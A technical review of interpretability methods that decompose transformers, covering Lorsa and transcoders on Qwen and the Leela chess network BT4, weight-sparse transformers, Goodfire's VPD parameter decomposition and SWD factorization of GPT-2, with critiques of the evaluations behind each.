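Neuronpedia's launch page and announcement explain how to read CRM graphs, but they give no replacement or completeness scores, no intervention results, and no measurements of the CRM running without error terms. Dictionary sizes and the number of active features are not enough to determine how accurate the replacement is.

Reconstruction error for each layer would not settle it either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which argues that many transcoder features are MLP neurons in disguise, compared transcoders with a simpler replacement. It keeps only the top k neurons of the original MLP and, in some versions, adds a trained correction to their output y. The smallest correction is a linear map of that output, and a larger one also includes a linear map of the MLP's input x:

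$$\hat{y} = W_{recon}\, y + b, \qquad \hat{y} = W_{recon}\, y + W_{skip}\, x + b$$

The share of variance the transcoders left unexplained was between the shares for these two versions. But putting the transcoders into the model changed its predictions substantially more, as measured by KL divergence, than any of the neuron-based versions did. Replacements with similar errors at the layer itself can affect the rest of the model very differently, probably because errors in some directions affect later layers much more than errors in others. A CRM has the same problem in its transcoders and may have it in its Lorsa layers too, so the useful test is to run the whole replacement and compare its predictions with Qwen's.

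Another reason to be careful with replacement scores is that a CRM graph can score lower than an MLP-only graph even when it explains each node just as well. An MLP-only graph uses the original attention heads, so moving a signal between tokens adds no error and no extra step. In a CRM graph, every such move goes through a Lorsa node, which has its own share of error. In the toy case where every node gets 80% of its input from features or embeddings, adding one Lorsa node to the three-step path lowers its score from 0.51 to 0.41. The score drops because the CRM graph includes a step that the MLP-only graph leaves unexplained.

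## Leela Chess Zero with attention and MLPs both decomposed

Researchers have published more tests of this pair of sparse layers on a chess network than on Qwen. Lin and colleagues trained a Lorsa layer and a transcoder for each of the 15 layers of BT4, a transformer from the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine uses the network to guide a search through many possible continuations before it moves. Lin and colleagues studied the network without the search. On its own, the network reads a position once and gives every legal move a probability.

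BT4 still plays at grandmaster level with its attention and MLPs both decomposed. It solved 99.6% of sampled mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of sampled mate-in-five puzzles. It also won all five games against a player rated above 2100, on a scale where the strongest humans reach about 3000.

### Why chess suits the method

Leela's network has one token for each of the 64 squares, so every square has its own activations and attention patterns, as Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Squares have no reading order, so each one can attend to all the others, whereas a token in a language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

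Not every chess transformer works like this. Some earlier systems represented a position by the list of moves that led to it, or made tokens out of the channels of a convolutional network, so an active feature had no place on the board. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, argue for squares as tokens and give the output the same structure. In their design, which they have also built into Leela, the final step turns each square's vector into a query for a piece leaving that square and a key for a piece arriving there. Up to a constant scaling, the logit for a move from square s to square t is

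$$logit_{s \to t} = (W_{from}\, x_s)^\top (W_{to}\, x_t)$$

BT4 also computes each move's logit from its source and target squares. A researcher tracing a move knows which two squares to start from.

The other advantage is that chess has exact rules, so a program can determine whether an enemy knight stands on a given square, or whether a bishop can reach that square, and compare the answer with a feature's activation. For most features in a language model, someone has to judge whether the text fits the feature's description.

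Attention in these networks is harder to explain in one respect, because BT4's attention layers include a module called Smolgen, which models how squares relate to each other. The module with this role in *Chessformer* computes a bias for every pair of squares from a compressed summary of the whole position and adds it to the query-key product. In one of the paper's examples, a white rook attends to a pinned black knight. The query-key part of the score picks out important pieces, and the bias picks out squares a rook's move away. If Smolgen works the same way, QK attribution could explain only part of an attention score in BT4, because the bias depends on the whole board through nonlinear layers and doesn't split into pairs of features.

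### Training and reconstruction

Lin and colleagues trained the sparse layers on positions from rated Lichess games. They used 800 million tokens (12.5 million positions) and kept another 100 million tokens for analysis. Each Lorsa layer and each transcoder has 16,384 features, 16 times the width of the residual stream, with 30 active per square. They added a loss term to limit dead features, initialized the Lorsa layers from the original heads, as OpenMOSS recommends, and also copied the Smolgen weights.

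The appendix reports two measures of reconstruction for every layer. The average length of the error is less than 0.3 times the average length of the true output, and the explained variance is above 0.6. Explained variance is the stricter measure because it first subtracts the average output, which a layer can reproduce with a constant. Lorsa has lower explained variance in the middle layers, which Lin and colleagues attribute to more complex movement of information there.

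Both measures apply to one layer at a time. The paper doesn't report how often BT4 would choose the same move with all 30 sparse layers in place, or how such a model would score on the puzzles. Testing it on the puzzles would have been natural, since they were already prepared and each has a known answer. The evidence about the free-running replacement is therefore no better than for Qwen.

### Checking features against the rules of chess

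Three players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations were and how complex the pattern was.

| Unit | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

Lin and colleagues hid the z-patterns of the Lorsa features so that the raters would not know which kind of unit they were looking at. The raters therefore saw where a feature was active but not which squares it had read from. A feature that is active wherever a bishop could move is hard to recognise without seeing the bishop highlighted. This may partly explain the gap between Lorsa and the transcoders, but the gap between either of them and the neurons is too large to explain that way.

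For selected features, Lin and colleagues also wrote a rule and used a program to check it on up to 1,000 activations per feature. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of rule-satisfying squares on which the feature is active.

| Type and layer | Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, 0 | Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
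| Lorsa, 0 | Opponent's queen, reading from own queen | 98.5% | 100% |
| Lorsa, 8 | Squares own bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Lorsa, 0 | Squares an opponent's rook covers along a rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Lorsa, 7 | Squares of the same colour as own king's | 100% | 8.6% |
| Transcoder, 13 | Square where own queen or rook gives check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Transcoder, 1 | Opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
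| Transcoder, 14 | Target square of the likeliest move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Transcoder, 14 | Source square of the likeliest move | 88.0% | 1.7% |

Simple features in the first layer match their rules almost perfectly, but tactical features match less well. Part of the shortfall comes from the test, which counts a feature as active whenever it exceeds 10% of its maximum activation and so treats many weak activations as mistakes.

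Low recall is the bigger problem. Every position has one most likely move, but the "source square" feature is active on that move's source square in only about 1 position in 60. The "same colour as the king" feature is active on about 3 of the 32 squares that fit its rule. Lin and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. That is plausible, but it means the labels are too broad. A feature with high precision and very low recall is active almost only where its rule holds, but something the rule leaves out determines which of those cases activate it.

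Lin and colleagues chose the listed features because they could interpret them, so the table doesn't show what share of all features has a clear meaning. They could not interpret some of the others, including features active on a large share of squares. Language models rarely produced a reliable description of a feature, even when the researchers supplied the position, the active squares and the main source squares.

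### Building a reasoning pathway

To explain a move, Lin and colleagues build what they call a reasoning pathway, a graph with sparse features as nodes. They find the edges by experiment. A steered run changes the residual stream h at the layer where feature i writes,

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, a_i\, f_{dec,i}$$

and then lets BT4 continue as usual. With α at −1, the change removes exactly what the feature contributed. The researchers then measure the effect on a move m and on each later feature j:

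$$E_{i \to m} = \tilde{P}(m) - P(m), \qquad E_{i \to j} = \frac{\tilde{a}_j - a_j}{a_j}$$

where the tilde marks values from the steered run. For the main case study, they kept the 200 features with the most influence on a move and connected two of them if removing the earlier one changed the later one by more than 10%. They then grouped related features by hand to make the drawing readable.

This graph differs from the linear attribution graphs built from transcoders because all the computation after the change happens in BT4's own attention layers and MLPs. The sparse layers provide the directions to remove and the activations to measure, but don't replace any of BT4's layers during the run. The attention patterns can also change, so the measurements include a feature's effect on where later heads attend, which a graph with frozen patterns leaves out.

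The tradeoff is that the edges into a feature no longer add up exactly to its value. Without error nodes, a pathway omits whatever the sparse layers failed to reconstruct, so its completeness and replacement scores cannot be calculated. Later layers can also compensate for a missing feature.

An edge also measures a total effect, including effects that pass through other nodes. Suppose removing feature A halves B, removing B halves C, and A affects C only through B. If the effects are roughly linear, removing A lowers C by about 25%. That is above the threshold, so the pathway includes an edge from A to C even though A has no direct effect on C. An attribution graph would have only the edges from A to B and from B to C.

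The method also takes more computation. One position has 57,600 active features (30 per square in each of 30 sparse layers), and measuring each separately takes that many runs.

Lin and colleagues varied α from −2 to 2 for 10 randomly chosen features in each of 100 positions. The average absolute correlation between α and the effect on the most likely move was 0.96, so ranking single features by removing them gives about the same order as using a smaller or larger change. The test does not cover changes to several features at once, which the case study relies on.

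### A checkmate that BT4 ranked second

In the paper's main example, White can checkmate immediately with Qxh7+, in which the queen on h3 captures the pawn on h7. The bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's rook on f7 cannot defend h7 because Black's own knight on g7 blocks it. BT4 gave this move 28.8%. It gave 35.8% to fxg7+, in which a pawn captures the knight, and 26.1% to Qxd7, an exchange of queens.

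Lin and colleagues first looked for features related to the bishop and found three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that are active on h7 and read from d3. The vectors these features write have cosine similarities from 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs, so the network seems to write the same information several times. When the researchers set the attention from d3 to h7 to zero in all three features, the probability of Qxh7+ fell from 28.75% to 23.35%. Steering all three with α at −2 reduced it to 0.7%. The smaller drop better indicates how much BT4 relied on these features, because setting α to −2 removes their contribution and also writes its opposite into the residual stream.

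The rook test is more convincing. A Lorsa feature in layer 0 marks squares that an enemy rook covers along its rank. In this position it is active on g7, where the knight stands, and inactive on h7. The researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn. The probability of Qxh7+ fell to 9.32%. Two features became inactive on h7, one for a knight blocking a rook's protection and one for queen checks near the enemy king. A checkmate feature in layer 13 fell by 31.5%. Chess gives an independent reason to expect changes in this direction, since a defended h7 would spoil the mate. The paper doesn't report a control that copies an unrelated feature's activation of similar size to h7, so some of the drop could come from any disturbance to that square.

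The third finding concerns why BT4 undervalued the mate. Removing White's pawn on g2 from the board made Qxh7+ the clear favourite, and removing only the "own pawn" feature on g2 did almost the same:

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed from g2 | Pawn feature removed on g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

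This is strong evidence that the feature carries information about that pawn. Lin and colleagues argue that the pawn makes BT4 overvalue its defensive position and miss the win. The g2 pawn protects the queen on h3. Removing the pawn feature lowered a "queen exchange" feature on h3 by 37%, and that feature tends to be more active when the queen is protected (correlation 0.52). The pawn's absence also moved a feature for enemy rook or queen threats from g2 to g7, which would make fxg7+ look riskier.

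These later steps explain little of the change. Steering the queen-exchange feature with α at −2 raised Qxh7+ by 3.62 percentage points, while removing the pawn feature raised it by about 62. The same steering raised Qxd7 by 2.03 points, whereas removing the pawn feature almost eliminated that move. Copying the threat feature to g7 lowered fxg7+ by only 3.2 points.

Removing the pawn feature raised the logit of Qxh7+ by 1.5, but it lowered fxg7+ by 3.1 and Qxd7 by 4.2. Those two drops alone would have raised the probability of the mate to about 72%, if all other logits had stayed the same. It therefore seems more important to explain how the pawn feature affects the two rival moves than how it affects Qxh7+.

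### Competing moves

Lin and colleagues then compared the pathways of BT4's two most likely moves across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and calculated the path overlap, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. They grouped the positions by the difference in probability between the two moves.

| Positions | Path overlap | Approximate number shared out of 100 |
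|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident (difference of at least 0.8) | 1.63% | 3 |
| Confused (difference of at most 0.2) | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | less than 1 |

They conclude that BT4 evaluates different moves in parallel, mostly with separate features, and that the separation is greater when the model is more certain. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* supports the claim about parallel evaluation. It found evidence that Leela's network considers several possible sequences of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though how it does so varies greatly with the position.

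The link with certainty is less secure, because the measure uses probabilities, which must add up to 1. Suppose the two moves have probabilities of 90% and 10%. If removing a feature lowers the first probability, it must raise the second, so the feature can't count as support for both moves. If Lin and colleagues rank features by how much they support a move, this alone pushes the overlap towards zero, and confident positions come closest to this example. Ranking by the size of the effect, whether positive or negative, would instead push the overlap in such a position towards 100%, which is far from what they found. Repeating the comparison with logits would remove the problem.

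Two further measures track how features affect each other. Path cohesion is the average relative change in a later feature after removing an earlier one from the same pathway. Path coupling is the same average for pairs with one feature from each pathway. In confident positions, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%. Features for the same move sit on the same squares, where they affect each other most easily, and this could explain some of the gap. It does not seem to be the main reason, because coupling was only slightly higher than usual when both moves started from the same square.

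Over 1,000 random positions, the share of the total effect that came from features on a move's source and target squares also rose gradually with depth and was close to 1 by the last layer. The high final share follows from the network's design, because the last step computes a move's logit from those two squares alone, but the design doesn't imply that the rise would be gradual.

In the late layers, attention has to bring information to the squares of the move being chosen. In another of the paper's positions, BT4 finds a mate in two that begins with a knight sacrifice on g6 and ends with a rook on h4. Features for the rook's attack are active on h4 while the network is still choosing the first move. They can influence that choice only if attention brings their information to the square the knight leaves or to g6, where it lands. The pathway includes a Lorsa feature in the last layer that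 brings it to g6. Jenner and colleagues had already found evidence of look-ahead in Leela by studying particular attention heads, and the pathway adds which features are at each end of the transfer.

### The claim to be first

Lin and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their paper is the first to decompose a transformer's computation "on both MLP and attention modules for interpretability". Their own group's earlier papers make this claim hard to accept as stated. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (February 2024), He, Ge and colleagues trained dictionaries on the output of every attention layer and every MLP in a six-layer transformer that makes legal moves in Othello. They traced features through the original MLPs with an approximation that holds part of each neuron's activation function constant, and they split attention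 scores into contributions from pairs of features.

Ge and colleagues replaced that approximation with transcoders in GPT-2 three months later. By April 2025, He and colleagues had combined Lorsa with transcoders in their two-layer model and called the result a "fully sparsified replacement model". Zhengfu He, Xuyang Ge and Xipeng Qiu co-wrote all three papers and the one on BT4. The report on CRMs, also from OpenMOSS, is dated February 2026, two months before the BT4 preprint.

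There is more support for the narrower claim that this was the first decomposition of both attention and MLP layers in a strong chess network. The most similar work is a cross-layer transcoder that Monroe and colleagues trained on Maia-3, their model for predicting human moves, but it covers only the MLPs. Lin and colleagues expect their method to work on any transformer, but they have applied it only to BT4. They also built pathways mainly for moves with a probability above 25%, where the effects are easier to distinguish from noise, so there is less evidence that the method works for moves to which BT4 assigns a low probability.

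## Replacements built from sparse weights

Lorsa layers, transcoders and SAEs are extra networks that researchers train to imitate a model's layers or describe its activations. Another approach keeps the ordinary transformer, with its attention heads, softmax and neurons, and simplifies its weights. One version trains a model with almost all its weights at zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. Another splits an existing model's weight matrices into simple pieces. Both treat the query and key weights the same way as the MLP weights, so the parts a researcher interprets also compute the attention pattern.

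### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In an ordinary model, a neuron can read from and write to every channel (coordinate) of the residual stream vector, so training can spread a concept over many channels and neurons. This is much harder when each neuron has only a few connections, which should push the model to give each concept its own channels and neurons.

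After every training step, the method keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a connection can come back if it proves useful. Training starts with all weights allowed to be nonzero, and the share kept usually shrinks over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is left. The method also limits activations, but less strictly, keeping about a quarter of them.

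For a model of fixed size, fewer nonzero weights meant simpler circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed simplified the circuits and improved the predictions.

To measure how simple the circuits are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest set of nodes that still performs well when every other node is fixed at its average activation. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a single nonzero weight. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model severely hurt its performance, which is good evidence that the model relies on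 them.

### A circuit that closes a string

A Python string has to close with the same kind of quote that opened it, single or double. The sparse model's circuit for choosing the closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP read the opening quote token. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a quote is there. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it indicates which kind it is.

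A later attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. Its query is a positive constant at the last token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score is 6 for the opening quote and 0 for four other tokens. Softmax then gives the opening quote $e^6/(e^6+4)$, or 99%, of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, the head writes 0.99 or −0.99, and the sign determines which closing quote the model predicts.

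Unlike the frozen World War II graph, this circuit includes the cause of the head's attention, a single key channel that a reader can trace back through one neuron to the quote.

The circuit for closing nested lists is more complicated, but it gave Gao and colleagues a testable prediction. The model has to choose between one closing bracket and two. A head with an almost constant attention pattern averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head compares the average with a threshold. The average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens, for example, but 0.05 over 40. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did, even without pruning. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

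Most circuits are less clean than the one for strings. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses 9 of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. The description of the bracket circuit also omits 59 other attention channels and neurons, with 1,217 connections between them. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

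### The cost, and bridges to an existing model

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect weight-sparse models ever to be as capable as the best dense models.

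A sparse model could still be useful as a stand-in for a dense model that already exists. For this, Gao and colleagues train the sparse model together with a set of bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP. A bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which turns the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a linear decoder $g_i$, which converts it back. With $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ for the two streams at layer i, the first loss term is

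$$L_{NMSE} = \sum_i \Big[ NMSE\big(f_i(h_i^{d}),\, h_i^{s}\big) + NMSE\big(g_i(h_i^{s}),\, h_i^{d}\big) \Big]$$

where NMSE is the squared error divided by the size of the target.

Matching activations does not guarantee that the layers compute the same thing, so training adds two further loss terms that use mixtures of the two models. In one, the dense model runs up to layer i, the encoder converts its stream, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. In the other, the sparse model runs first and the dense model finishes. Both terms penalise the KL divergence from the dense model's prediction. A four-layer transformer has eight attention and MLP layers, which makes $2^8 = 256$ possible mixtures, but training uses only those that switch models once.

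The bridge experiments tested whether a change to one readable channel in a four-layer sparse model would carry over to a four-layer dense model. On a prompt with a double-quoted string, the researchers changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single quote, then used the bridge to map that change onto the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

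The second experiment used a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. The prompt ended in "return True", which should not be followed by a colon. Moving the channel towards its value for "while True" made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker than for quotes.

A bridged sparse model is structurally complete in all three senses, since it computes its own attention patterns and runs without error terms. The evidence that it explains the dense model is much weaker. The two experiments suggest that the dense model has directions for quote type and for lines that need a colon, and that the bridges find them. But the dense model could locate the opening quote using query and key weights quite different from the sparse model's. A stronger test would be to remove the quote detector through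 the bridge and check whether the dense model's heads stop attending to the quote.

### Splitting a model's weights into components

Training a sparse model is unnecessary if the dense model's own weights can be divided into meaningful parts. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It builds on Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, whose method had worked mainly on toy models. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a small remainder:

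$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent reads along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate concepts that share dimensions.

All the subcomponents together simply give back the original model (apart from the remainder), so the explanation has to come from leaving most of them out. A separate network estimates an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token position. Training penalises high importances, which keeps the list of needed subcomponents short. The model should then make nearly the same predictions with any weights of the form

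$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top + m_\Delta\, \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \quad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 must stay fully on, while one with importance 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between. Training uses both random values of m and adversarial ones, which an optimiser picks to do as much damage as possible.

This rule is stricter than switching off all the unneeded subcomponents at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so that looser test would classify both as unimportant. Removing only one changes the logit by 3, so VPD has to classify both as important. The rule also prevents the method from learning a separate subcomponent for every training example, because those meant for other examples would interfere whenever they were partly on.

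The Goodfire team decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 were active at each position. The table gives the model's loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token). The decomposed versions leave out the remainder Δ.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss |
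|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All | 2.72 |
| Unneeded ones partly on, at random | 2.84 |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The loss rises from 2.71 to 2.95, a level the original model reached after only about 11% of its training. The decomposition also fails when an adversary searches for harmful combinations of subcomponents to remove. After 20 steps of this search, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Some subcomponents that the method labels unneeded therefore matter a great deal in certain combinations. The team expects that better training could reduce this weakness, but it does not aim for complete robustness, because an adversary can also exploit harmless noise.

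VPD's sparse form cannot run without the original model, because the importance network uses the original's activations from every layer to determine which subcomponents to keep. VPD can run alone with all subcomponents switched on, but that version does not simplify the model.

### Attention in terms of components

Since VPD splits the query and key matrices separately, an attention score becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

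$$s^h_{qk} = \sum_{c,c'} \big(V_{Q,c}^\top x_q\big)\, \big(U^{h\,\top}_{Q,c}\, U^{h}_{K,c'}\big)\, \big(V_{K,c'}^\top x_k\big)$$

up to scaling and the effect of rotary position embeddings. Here h is the head, and $U^h$ is the part of a subcomponent's write vector that belongs to it. This is similar to Anthropic's QK attribution, except that the terms come from the model's weights and not from features of the residual stream. Unlike in Anthropic's QK diagonalization, any query subcomponent can interact with any key subcomponent. The second layer of the Goodfire model uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which make 720 pairs.

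One pair in that layer attends to recent tokens. Its two subcomponents are active on about 97% and almost 100% of tokens, and they interact strongly at short distances in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect. In a more selective pair, the query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and the key subcomponent responds to "it", so together they pick out phrases like "it is". This pair works mainly through one head and more weakly through another. It sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

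VPD's importances can only separate parts that the model doesn't always need. A comment under the LessWrong post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position.

The strict removal test also changes what counts as a complete explanation of a prompt. On "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". A graph of six subcomponents raises this to 0.895 and is easy to interpret. One path carries the information that "princess" is female forward through attention, and the other detects that "lost" may take an object pronoun. But when an adversary partly restores other subcomponents, the probability falls below 0.0005. A graph trained to withstand such changes needs 150 subcomponents, and even then the adversary can lower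 the probability to 0.443.

The six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out whatever normally suppresses competing predictions. The team argues in its Alignment Forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this casts some doubt on small circuits found by other methods. That seems fair for methods that choose nodes by switching off everything else and checking the answer. Attribution graphs from transcoders select nodes differently, so the result does not directly apply to them.

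### Factoring each matrix into two sparse ones

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, return to sparse connections but start from a trained dense model. Their method, SWD, approximates each weight matrix W by a product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Writing activations as row vectors, the output becomes

$$hW \approx hAB = \sum_i z_i\, B_{i,:}, \qquad z_i = h A_{:,i}$$

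Each index i defines a unit. The unit computes a number $z_i$, which is a weighted sum of a few input channels with weights from column i of A. It then writes $z_i$ to a few output channels, with weights from row i of B. A researcher can score, keep or remove a unit much as they would a transcoder feature.

The method chooses A and B to minimise the error on real activations, under a limit K on the number of nonzero entries:

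$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}_h \lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert A \rVert_0 + \lVert B \rVert_0 \le K$$

Finding the best solution is computationally intractable, so an algorithm from model compression looks for a good one. It alternates between improving A with B fixed and improving B with A fixed, keeping only the largest entries each time. Using real activations helps it assign the limited number of connections to directions the model uses. A version without text data came closer to the original weights but predicted text less well when the factors were very sparse.

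Replacing a single matrix with SWD takes little data. SWD needed 16,384 tokens to replace the output matrix of one MLP in GPT-2 Small and come within 0.0009 of the original loss, while transcoders that reached a similar loss had trained on about 2 million.

### Replacing every matrix in GPT-2 Small

Yan and colleagues then factored all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small (four in each of its 12 layers) at once. They left the embeddings, normalisation steps, softmax and neuron activation functions unchanged. The factors have 26.77 million nonzero entries, about 32% of the number of weights they replace.

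Each factorisation was fairly accurate by itself, but the loss with all of them in place was 3.90. The team repaired much of this damage by fine-tuning the nonzero entries on next-token prediction. They kept every zero at zero, so no unit gained a connection.

| Model | Tokens used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| SWD, factored only | 4.19 million | 3.90 |
| SWD after fine-tuning | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse pretraining | 2.88 billion | 3.45 |

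The paper plots the dense GPT-2's loss as a line but doesn't give its value, so readers can't tell from the table how much of the lost accuracy the fine-tuning recovered. The improvement in loss from 3.90 to 3.44 lowers perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, from 49 to 31.

Yan and colleagues trained the sparse-pretraining model in the last row from scratch, using a version of Gao and colleagues' method. They used a checkpoint from partway through training, when the model had almost the same number of nonzero weights as the SWD model. SWD reached the same loss with less than 1% of the tokens, but that count leaves out the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Leaving it out is reasonable if the aim is to explain GPT-2, but the comparison does not show that SWD is a more efficient way to build a sparse model from scratch.

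Both models are also much less sparse than the ones with the cleanest circuits. About 1 in 3 of their weights is nonzero, compared with about 1 in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. If each of the 48 matrices has the method's standard 768 units, a unit has around 700 connections on average, whereas the four main components of the string circuit had 41 connections in total.

The fine-tuned model runs by itself, with its own attention patterns and no error terms, so its loss of 3.44 tests a free-running replacement. OpenMOSS did not publish such a test for its CRM of Qwen. But the loss measures how well the model predicts text, not how closely it follows GPT-2. Fine-tuning trained the model to predict the next token on educational web pages, so some of the gain may come from adapting to those pages. Fine-tuning to match GPT-2's own predictions, as Lindsey and colleagues did with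 transcoders, guards against this. Measuring the KL divergence between GPT-2 and the SWD model before and after fine-tuning would show how much of the improvement comes from returning to GPT-2's behaviour.

### Circuits on four tasks

To compare circuits, Yan and colleagues rank a model's units by their estimated effect on a task and take the top k. They then measure sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the share of the model's score that remains when only those units work normally and all others are held at their average. Necessity is how far the score drops when only the chosen units are held at their average. They measure a circuit's size by the number of nonzero weights attached to its units.

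With the whole model replaced, SWD and sparse pretraining needed similar numbers of connections to complete a range of years with a later year and to choose a gendered pronoun. The other two tasks were naming the right person in "Mary and John" sentences and filling in the next argument in a Python docstring. On these, SWD's circuits still worked, but removing the sparse-pretrained model's circuits had almost no effect or raised the score.

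The comparison may be unfair to sparse pretraining. The candidates for SWD included units in the attention matrices, but the candidates for the sparse-pretrained model were only MLP neurons. In GPT-2, the "Mary and John" task depends heavily on attention heads that copy names. If the sparse model also uses attention heads to copy names, no set of MLP neurons could capture the whole mechanism.

The same paper compares SWD with VPD on single matrices in several models and on one whole MLP, but not on a full-model replacement. The SWD team ran this comparison, not Goodfire. With its original training objective, VPD never matched the other methods' loss on GPT-2's output matrix, even after 1.6 billion tokens, so the team used a variant trained to reproduce that matrix's output in the circuit tests instead. SWD needed fewer connections than this variant on all four GPT-2 tasks.

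That variant appears to drop the random and adversarial removals, which are the main point of VPD. It is also unclear how well VPD's settings for a whole model suit a single matrix. The result is therefore good evidence that SWD approximates a matrix efficiently, but weak evidence about which method better describes a model's mechanisms.

Goodfire's own comparison of VPD with transcoders has a similar problem. When each method used its usual training objective, VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active units. But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders usually train on each layer's output. When Goodfire gave all methods the same objective, VPD's overall advantage disappeared, although VPD held up better than the transcoders when tested on an objective it had not trained on.

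### An attention head in layer 9

SWD's factors can also explain an attention score as a sum over pairs of query and key units. To find an example, Yan and colleagues took the five pairs with the strongest built-in interaction in each of GPT-2's 144 heads and tested them on three prompts. The clearest case was in head 3 of layer 9, on the text "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked".

The factors closely reproduced the head's original attention pattern, with an average KL divergence of 0.04 between the two patterns. One pair, query unit 266 and key unit 64, lowered the score of the first token, "When", and raised the scores of most later tokens. Removing query unit 266 shifted attention sharply to "When". The average KL divergence from the intact pattern was then 2.5, and one attention weight changed by 0.775.

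This example convincingly shows that the unit affects where the head attends. Many heads attend mainly to the first token when they are otherwise inactive, and unit 266 seems to keep this head from doing so. But the example does not explain what the unit responds to in the text, or why the head should be active at this point. It is also the clearest of 2,160 combinations, so it may not be typical.

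### Whether each unit has one meaning

Transcoder and Lorsa features have been evaluated with blind ratings, automated explanation tests and, in chess, comparisons with exact rules. There is less evidence of this kind for units made from weights, and the amount varies greatly among the three methods.

The Goodfire team tested VPD's subcomponents by showing a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was active and one on which it was not, then asking it to find the odd one out, which should be easier when the active texts have something in common. After the team discarded importances below 0.1, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder features trained in the usual way. Individual subcomponents can still be mixed when the average score is good. One of the six in the small graph for the princess prompt responds to female names and text about women, but also to a range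 of other contexts, many of them apparently scientific.

Gao and colleagues mostly checked nodes inside three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. Each circuit took about a day of work. Some of these nodes kept a single meaning across all the training text, but others did not. In more complex tasks, the model often spread a concept over several nodes that also did other things. Some nodes also carry information, such as the depth of a nested list, in how strongly they activate, so explaining them requires more than knowing when they are active.

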